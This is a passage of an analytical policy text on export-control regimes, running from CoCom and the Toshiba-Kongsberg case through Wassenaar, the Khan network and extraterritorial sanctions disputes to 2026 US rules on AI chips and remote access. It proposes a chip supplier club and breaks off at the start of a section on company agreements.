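The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules was already under way. Moscow had learned from a spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers need smooth, complicated blades, which are cut by milling machines that can move their tools along many axes, or independent directions, at once. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which the electronics group Toshiba held 50.8%, made one with nine axes.

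Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, first approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, acted as broker. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that steered the machines, along with software for designing propellers. In 1981 the parties signed contracts for the four machines, which cost $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

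Both companies applied for export licences and lied on the forms. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for civilian use in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for less advanced machinery. Both ministries approved the licences, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million, and passed them off as drilling machines.

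No Japanese official noticed that the machines leaving the country did not match the permit. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check their purchases. Wrubel, who relies heavily on press reports, writes that MITI had allegedly explained to Toshiba Machine in a memo how to get round CoCom's rules.

Japanese and American accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In the Japanese account, the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money to keep quiet, didn't get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced together the evidence from other clues. An American newspaper published the story in April 1987, six years after the contracts.

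Toshiba then hired a New York law firm to investigate. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* says the firm's report described disguised machines, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the lawyers found the sales were approved at the highest level of Toshiba Machine, but cleared the parent company's staff. Because the parent was paying for the investigation, the finding that cleared its staff is less persuasive than the one against Toshiba Machine.

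It is still unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. A Pentagon official put the cost of regaining the American lead at $25 billion to $30 billion. But US officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, and Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

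Toshiba had an obvious motive for saying so, but other companies had been selling too. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, compared with Toshiba Machine's eight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Kongsberg had made the controls for those machines as well. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, concludes that few NATO members were adequately enforcing their own laws.

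### Who punished the companies

CoCom could not fine anyone, so punishment was up to national governments. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Two top executives of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

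The export ban mattered far more than the fine. King's College London puts its cost to Toshiba Machine at over $100 million, while the two sales had brought in about $28 million. If the ban cost exactly $100 million, and we compare only sales gained and lost, the deals were financially worthwhile unless the company thought it had more than a 28% chance of getting caught. If the fine had been the only penalty, they would have been worthwhile even if discovery were certain.

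Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras, and the Senate wanted to ban Toshiba's products for up to five years. Reagan opposed mandatory sanctions in September 1987, arguing that "the real problem lies in the shortcomings of national export control systems" (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress eventually passed milder sanctions in the 1988 trade act. The act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred the US government from buying from them or their parent companies for the same period, with some exceptions. Japan objected that stopping sensitive exports was its own responsibility.

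Reagan was right about the national systems. According to the National Academies, Japan joined CoCom in 1952 but waited until 1987 to amend its trade law so that MITI could restrict exports for international security as well as economic reasons. It also doubled the number of investigators. Norway proposed random checks inside companies, about 50% more licensing staff, and ten years instead of two to prosecute an offence. Two years was too short, because the Toshiba sale had taken more than four years to come to light.

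A government that joins a supplier club promises more than it can deliver alone. It can refuse an export licence, but unless it inspects the goods, it relies on the applicant to describe them honestly.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members wanted to trade with Russia. In 1996 a larger club, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took over its work on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Two narrower clubs already existed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Missile Technology Control Regime concentrates on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

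| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile regime | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1950 | 1975 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Members | 17 at the end | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| Russia | target | member | member | member |
| China | target | member | outside | outside |
| If one member opposes another's sale | could veto an exception | consultation | consultation | no veto |

Wassenaar's members agree on their control lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale. A state may approve a sensitive dual-use export that another member refused in the previous three years, but it should inform the others within 60 days. CoCom's members had a common enemy and could at least try to stop each other's sales to it, whereas Wassenaar has no named target.

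### The dispute over intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. They wanted to stop Western companies from selling spyware to governments that abuse human rights. One new entry concerned "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

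Security researchers need much of the same knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes a working attack to prove the flaw is real. If a researcher in France sent the attack and an explanation to a software company in California, that could count as an export and require a licence. Two engineers at the same multinational but in different countries could also need a licence to discuss the flaw, even while criminals were already exploiting it.

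The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Other companies feared the rule would harm bug bounties, the rewards they pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

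This time the American delegation included technical experts from industry, among them Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's bug bounty programme, and Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the entry on software to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

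The new text solved most of the researchers' problem, but it didn't settle which spyware sales a government should refuse. In 2015, after the controls had taken effect in Italy, the Italian government gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries. It revoked the licence only in 2016, after leaked documents had revealed the company's customers.

Controls on AI models that can hack would probably face the same difficulty, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Governments would benefit from consulting AI developers and security researchers before agreeing on a definition. The developers would argue for a narrow one, so officials would also need technical advice from people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

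### Parallel controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement updates its control lists by consensus, so Russia can veto any change. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked most substantial changes, including proposed controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

Other members have gone ahead without it. Spain introduced controls on quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (the basic units of quantum computing) and low error rates. The Netherlands restricted some chipmaking equipment. Britain, Canada and others adopted similar rules in 2024. Several used the same 34-qubit threshold, so officials had evidently coordinated somewhere else. The British government cited national security and wouldn't explain the number.

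In September 2024 the US Commerce Department added an incentive by letting companies ship some of these goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Matching national controls is quicker than persuading 42 states, and each government still licenses its own companies. But mistakes are more likely, because exporters must follow many national rules that may differ in detail, and a government may not hear that another has refused the same buyer.

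### The Khan network

Clubs restrain companies in member states, but Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found suppliers both inside and outside those states. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that served Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment group. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the names of companies that made their parts. He used both to help build Pakistan's nuclear bomb. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

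In the late 1990s, Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with up to 10,000 centrifuges. Buhary Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, coordinated much of the work from Dubai. A Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made aluminium parts, Turkish workshops supplied electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the piping. Swiss and German engineers helped run the project. No single shipment needed to look like an enrichment plant, and the Malaysian company said it thought its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

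In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to Italy and found centrifuge parts from Malaysia on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without his government's approval, which many outside experts doubt.

Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Malaysia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates did not. A.Q. Khan's network could get skills and equipment from countries with export controls, then manufacture and transship goods in countries with weaker ones. Better enforcement in Europe would have helped, but the group's members could not send inspectors into a Malaysian factory, and Malaysia had made no commitments to them.

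### A duty on every state

The UN Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. The vote was unanimous, and the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states, whatever treaties they have signed. The resolution requires every state to forbid private actors to make, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the means to deliver them, and to prohibit attempts, assistance and financing. To enforce these laws, states must secure sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods passing through their ports.

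A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done, but it cannot punish a state that does little. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. Some developing countries disliked the Council legislating for states with no seat on it. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, shared that concern but voted in favour.

A Security Council resolution on AI, similar to Resolution 1540, could apply to countries that supplier clubs would not invite. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, though, and China would be unlikely to support one that restricted its own access to chips. Resolution 1540 passed partly because it did not restrict the permanent members' arsenals. It is aimed at people and bodies acting without the lawful authority of any state, so it would not help against a developer whose government approved of the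 work. The Council might agree more easily on a duty to stop private groups from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and Resolution 1540's ban on assistance already covers part of that duty.

### Who would have to join a chip club

Chips suit a supplier club well. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He writes that the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five governments refused a licence, a buyer would have trouble finding an equally good supplier.

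Three of Belfield's five, the United States, Japan and South Korea, were original signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. The other seven were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Taiwan did not sign, but it could still take part informally, since it already runs its own export controls and a club does not require members to sign a treaty.

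The declaration does not yet create a supplier club like CoCom. It contains no joint list, no promise to refuse licences and no rule against undercutting. The participants call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor" and plan five working groups. Mint, citing the Financial Times, says they also intend to draw up a joint list.

Including Singapore and the Emirates makes sense even though neither makes leading AI chips, because goods can leak through trading centres. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records. Officials later visited the company, and a criminal investigation began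 in 2025. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June of that year. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The visit was the kind of check that Japanese officials failed to make on Toshiba Machine. It also shows why a chip club would want Malaysia as a member. Malaysia was not among the declaration's first signatories.

American policy may be a harder problem than membership. In 2025 President Trump lifted restrictions on some chip sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds, according to a column in Mint. Washington has since tightened its controls, but an ally whose companies lose Chinese customers could reasonably ask whether the United States would change course again if offered money. The same question arose about France in the case of the French presses.

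The US government has also tried to sort buyers on its own. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule exempting certain allies from its chip controls. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided". In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which a single government could both adopt and abandon quickly.

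### What the Secure Chips Agreement adds

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give excluded countries a way to qualify as buyers. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met safety and security standards for training leading models. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states export nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards.

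He would build the agreement in four steps:

- The members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
- Each company in the supply chain becomes responsible for the chips it holds, and auditors check a random sample.
- Manufacturers add security features to the chips, which might verify their location or limit how many can work together.
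- The members stop selling to states outside the agency.

The registry would address the weakness that Toshiba Machine exploited. If a company said it had sent 1,000 chips to Singapore, an auditor could look for those particular chips there. If any were missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield also keeps the list short. He cites an estimate that advanced AI chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the trade would be unaffected.

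He expects countries to comply mainly because chips go out of date fast. A country could not stockpile enough to stay competitive for long, so it would have a continuing reason to meet the standards. He also expects members to refuse sales to any "compute haven" that tried to attract developers with lax rules.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate is much higher. He also assumed that the United States was moving towards regulating its leading developers. It would now be asking the Emirates to adopt rules that it does not have itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, but it at least promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Belfield admits that large chip buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement.

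### Cartels and substitutes

Countries outside a club often regard it as a cartel. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement called CoCom "technological imperialism", and Mikhail Gorbachev complained in 1989 that it had severely damaged East-West relations. The suspicion had some basis, because CoCom members accused each other of using the controls to win business.

A country excluded from a supplier club can also develop the technology itself. In 1991 India ordered cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. The United States imposed sanctions, saying the deal broke the missile regime's rules. In 1993 Russia agreed to supply the engines but not the technology. India developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014, and joined the missile regime in 2016.

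The pressure on Russia probably delayed India by many years, though India might have struggled with the technology anyway. The Soviet Union copied IBM's machines for its main mainframe computers and stayed behind. Historians disagree about how much of that lag was due to CoCom and how much to the Soviet economy.

China has more money and engineers than India had in the 1990s, and a far larger home market. Some of its developers are reportedly switching to Chinese chips. China has also shown that it can restrict exports of gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need, so it could retaliate against members of a chip club.

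A delay of a few years could still be valuable if the members used it to agree on safety rules or develop better ways of checking compliance, but much less so if they only built more powerful models. Once Chinese chips were good enough, the members would have to negotiate with Beijing anyway, and access to the members' chips would no longer be much of an inducement. That is a reason to offer China conditional access early. Belfield's plan would allow this, although he thinks an agency without China is more likely at first.

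## Multinationals under orders from several governments

In a supplier club, each government licenses its own companies, but two or three governments may claim the same multinational and give it different orders. A negotiator who hopes a home state can speak for a developer therefore has to know how the law decides which state a company belongs to.

### A company's nationality

In international law, the right to protect a company usually belongs to the state where it is registered. This rule comes from a dispute over Barcelona Traction, which supplied power in Catalonia but was registered in Toronto in 1911 and had mostly Belgian shareholders. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one, holding that the right to protect the company belonged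 to Canada. Canada had given up pressing Spain years earlier, but this did not entitle Belgium to take over. The Court worried that competing claims from shareholders' governments would cause confusion, because shares change hands so often.

The judgment is about which government can bring a claim on behalf of a company. Governments use other tests, such as who owns a company or where its head office is, to decide which companies they can give orders to. American sanctions on Cuba, for example, apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

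A subsidiary that OpenAI registered in Ireland would be Irish under the Court's test, and American as well under an ownership test. If the two governments disagreed, OpenAI could replace directors who ignored the US government, but the new directors would still have to obey Irish law.

The US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers that were going on to China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and in 1965 a French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract. The Treasury then dropped the matter, on the ground that Fruehauf no longer controlled its subsidiary.

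### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, Western European companies won contracts to help the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres from Siberia towards Western Europe. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded by stopping American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies could still supply much of what the pipeline needed.

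In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. It applied even to contracts already signed. European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they objected that Washington was making law for companies in Europe. They also pointed out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

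Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to make 21 compressors, which push gas along a pipeline. Its parent told it to stop. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the company's services under a 1959 ordinance and ordered it to deliver. Three days later, a Soviet freighter loaded the first three compressors at Le Havre, and the US Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from all American goods and technology. The parent unsuccessfully asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the penalty. Dresser France also lost access to the group's engineering database in Pittsburgh.

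Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to comply with the American ban. John Brown shipped its turbines, and the United States penalised it too.

In the Netherlands, the dispute reached court through a private contract. Sensor Nederland, which belonged to an American group through a Dutch holding company, had sold a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations and help in the search for oil and gas. The geophones were going to the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the American ban prevented it from delivering them. On 17 September a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them by 18 October or pay a penalty of 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

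The court rejected each ground on which the United States might claim jurisdiction. Sensor was Dutch because it had registered in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries used the same test. The sale did not threaten American security in the sense that international law recognises, and it had no direct, unlawful effect on American territory. The court therefore found that the American rules did not excuse Sensor from its contract.

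Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, including no new gas contracts while they studied the matter. The same day, France denied joining any such agreement. Soviet gas began to reach France through the new pipeline in 1984.

### When foreign orders work

Washington could hurt the European companies in 1982 but could not stop the work. General Electric had already shipped some of the rotors for the turbines, and a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make more. The penalties also affected American parent companies. Caterpillar had lost Soviet orders for pipelaying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu.

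Such orders work better when the company needs something that only the United States can supply. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas, which needed access to the dollar payment system, pleaded guilty in New York to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. In 2018 the French oil company Total left a gas field in Iran after the United States restored sanctions, although a European Union regulation forbade European companies to comply with them. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing.

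The two French cases suggest that a government can force a delivery more easily than it can make a company stay in a market. France could tell Dresser France to load particular machines by a particular date, and check whether it had. Total could say it was leaving for commercial reasons, and the European Union had no practical way to make it invest.

An ally is most likely to resist when the foreign order breaks existing contracts, costs local jobs and serves a policy the ally has rejected. Those conditions would apply if Washington told an American cloud company in France to cut off a French AI developer. France might well requisition the data centre, but it would struggle to keep it running if the American parent controlled the software remotely, a problem that the loss of the Pittsburgh database caused in a milder form.

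### The foreign direct product rule

The United States still uses the idea behind Reagan's order to foreign licensees. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. An early version of the rule dates from 1959, but it became much more important in 2020, when the Commerce Department used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei.

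Suppose a start-up in Israel designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a local company in Malaysia buys it for a data centre. No American company takes part in the sale, and the chip may contain no American parts. The exporter still has to answer four questions:

1. Is the chip powerful enough? The department rates chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number they handle. Nvidia's H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The main limit is 4,800.
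2. Did American technology help to make it? It is enough that a major piece of equipment in the factory is itself a product of American technology. Nearly every leading chip factory has some.
3. Does the rule apply to the destination? For advanced chips it applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule keeps it that way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
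4. Does this buyer need a licence? Since November, exports to Malaysia have needed one unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

If all four answers are yes, someone in Taiwan must ask Washington for permission to send an Israeli chip to Malaysia.

The start-up may have trouble even earlier. Under the new rule, a factory needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The Commerce Department announced this on 15 November, the same day Israel signed the San Francisco declaration on supply chains.

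TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020, although Huawei was one of its largest customers. TSMC had no good replacement for its American equipment, and Taiwan's government did not order it to deliver. In 1982, by contrast, several European companies had both the parts they needed and their governments' support.

Even a chipmaker willing to follow export rules may not know who will end up with its chips. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. The US Commerce Department has since required chipmakers to presume that certain chips need a licence unless there is good evidence that they do not.

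### Why Washington negotiated over ASML

In December 2024 the department added two more foreign direct product rules. They aimed to slow China's advanced AI and its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One applied to foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls after years of negotiation, much of it about ASML.

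In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine, its most advanced type, to a customer in China. American officials first checked whether they could block the sale themselves. American law would have covered the machine if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, but they found that the parts fell short of that, Reuters reported. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government, which did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019.

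The United States could have rewritten its own rules to cover the machines, since ASML makes their light sources in San Diego, but a Dutch licence had practical advantages. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's factory and prosecute its managers, and a Dutch court would be unlikely to order a delivery that the Dutch government had forbidden. Pressure on the company alone might have led to another Sensor case, and would have encouraged ASML to replace its American parts.

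In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of more chipmaking equipment. Dutch controls on the more advanced models of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines took effect that September. In October the United States claimed control over sales of two further models to some Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for those two models in 2024, so that ASML could apply to its own government for export licences.

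China and some of ASML's customers also bargained. China's ambassador warned in 2020 that relations would suffer if the Dutch blocked ASML's sales. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they could, and China accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean customers of ASML with factories in China, won exemptions from American controls in 2022. Washington made the exemptions open-ended in 2023 and withdrew them in 2025.

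ASML argued in public that tighter export controls would push China to build its own machines. The Dutch government also wanted the company to keep growing in the Netherlands. After ASML hinted that it might expand abroad, the government promised €2.5 billion in March 2024 for housing, transport, training and other improvements around the company's headquarters. ASML could not veto the controls, but a negotiator who spoke only to the Dutch trade ministry would have missed much of what the ministry had to weigh.

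### Nexperia between two courts

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. Its dispute shows what can happen when two governments claim authority over one corporate group, although it is not an AI company. Its head office is in the Netherlands, and its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that, before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

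The trouble started with American rules. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended such listings to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. According to Dutch court papers, American officials had said that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over Nexperia's major decisions. It said it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China, according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In October a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive and took control of the company away from Wingtech. Beijing stopped Nexperia's exports from Dongguan, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips.

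Both governments backed down in November 2025, but the two halves of the company did not reunite. The Chinese half went looking for other suppliers of the silicon wafers it needed. Each side then turned to its local courts:

- A court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*.
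- In early November 2026 Wingtech disclosed that a court there had also barred six parties from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, as Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reported.
- Later that month the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million.

Wingtech said the Dutch order had no effect in China and that anyone who helped to undermine the Chinese court orders could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. This is the company's account in a state newspaper, but managers do face this difficulty, since obeying the court in Amsterdam may mean breaking an order from the court in Dongguan.

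The dispute was still going on in December 2026. The Dutch company is suing Wingtech for $2 billion, and the officials the Amsterdam court appointed are looking for investors. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive told Reuters the two halves might still reunite, and that Wingtech should be compensated fairly if they did not. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, on revenue of $2.04 billion, after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

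The Dutch authorities could replace the head of the group but not run the plant in Dongguan. Beijing could block the plant's exports but not restore Wingtech's control in the Netherlands. A government that seized an AI developer with data centres abroad could end up in a similar position, with the researchers but without most of the chips. It could also lose control of the model if the developer's foreign operations kept a copy of the weights.

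### Nvidia's bargains over China

Nvidia's home government has clear authority over it, yet the company's sales to China have depended on bargaining with two governments. When Washington first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips within the limits, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used. Washington tightened the limits a year later, so Nvidia designed the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

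Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The administration changed its mind in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. American law forbids charging for export licences, so the government collects the money as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

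Beijing resisted chip sales that Washington had allowed. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that the flaws existed, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Chinese customs reportedly held up H200 chips in January 2026 before the authorities approved some purchases. Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government also wanted customers for Huawei.

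Nvidia got the US government to change its policy within a few months, and the government now had a share in the sales it was supposed to restrict. Nvidia had much less influence in Beijing, where it could offer chips but not make anyone buy them.

### Renting instead of exporting

Requiring export licences was a poor way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in third countries, because the chips never entered China. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

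The November rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027, counted from the effective date. The Straits Times mistakenly reported the 90 days as a delay before the rule starts.

The limit is 12 million on the department's performance scale, or 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If a data centre in Malaysia rented 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the total would be

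800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million,

so it would need a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which prevents an operator from splitting the chips among several buildings. Subsidiaries of Chinese groups count as Chinese wherever they are. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

The rule applies to anyone who holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. If the operator starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies, the department treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. American companies are not exempt from this part of the rule, which matters because they run many of the data centres abroad.

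| Party | What it must do | Why it may be hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of chips or servers | Obtain the data centre's checks on its customers | Depends on what the data centre reports |
| Operator that already has chips | Get a licence to keep renting above the limit | Can go on using its chips without new supplies |
| Intermediary that rents and resells | Reveal who owns or controls it | May hide the final user |
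| Chinese AI developer | Nothing directly | Can use another provider or Chinese chips |
| Data centre in the United States | Nothing | The rule covers only foreign data centres |

A seller cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the department presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a forbidden use. Nvidia therefore has to supervise companies that Washington may never inspect. Operators that need new chips every year will probably cooperate, but the threat of losing future supplies matters much less to one that plans to use its current chips until they wear out.

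The legal basis is also uncertain. The department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. The department now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was Chinese, and it invites companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". An operator that relied on the earlier advice has a reasonable complaint, much like the European companies whose contracts Reagan overrode. But export control law exempts these rules from most of the usual judicial review, so a court challenge would be difficult.

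Washington also needs help from the countries where the data centres are located. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would help with American checks, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Most went straight to other countries, where Singapore's officials cannot follow them. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply.

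The Commerce Department is making threats as well as requests. In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. China's commerce ministry had warned in May 2025 that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break China's law against foreign sanctions. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, think a similar warning about the new rule would leave companies with business in both countries unable to obey both governments.

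Beijing could not easily do what France did in 1982, because the data centres are outside its territory. It could still pressure a Chinese-owned operator, or one that did not want to lose other business in China.

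## Agreements that companies sign themselves

When two governments claim authority over a multinational, a third government may find it simpler to get a promise from the company itself. The company can sign a contract with a government, usually for money. It can publish a pledge, which no treaty or statute requires. Or it can make a pact with its competitors.

| | Contract with a government | Public pledge | Pact between companies |
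|---|---|---|---|
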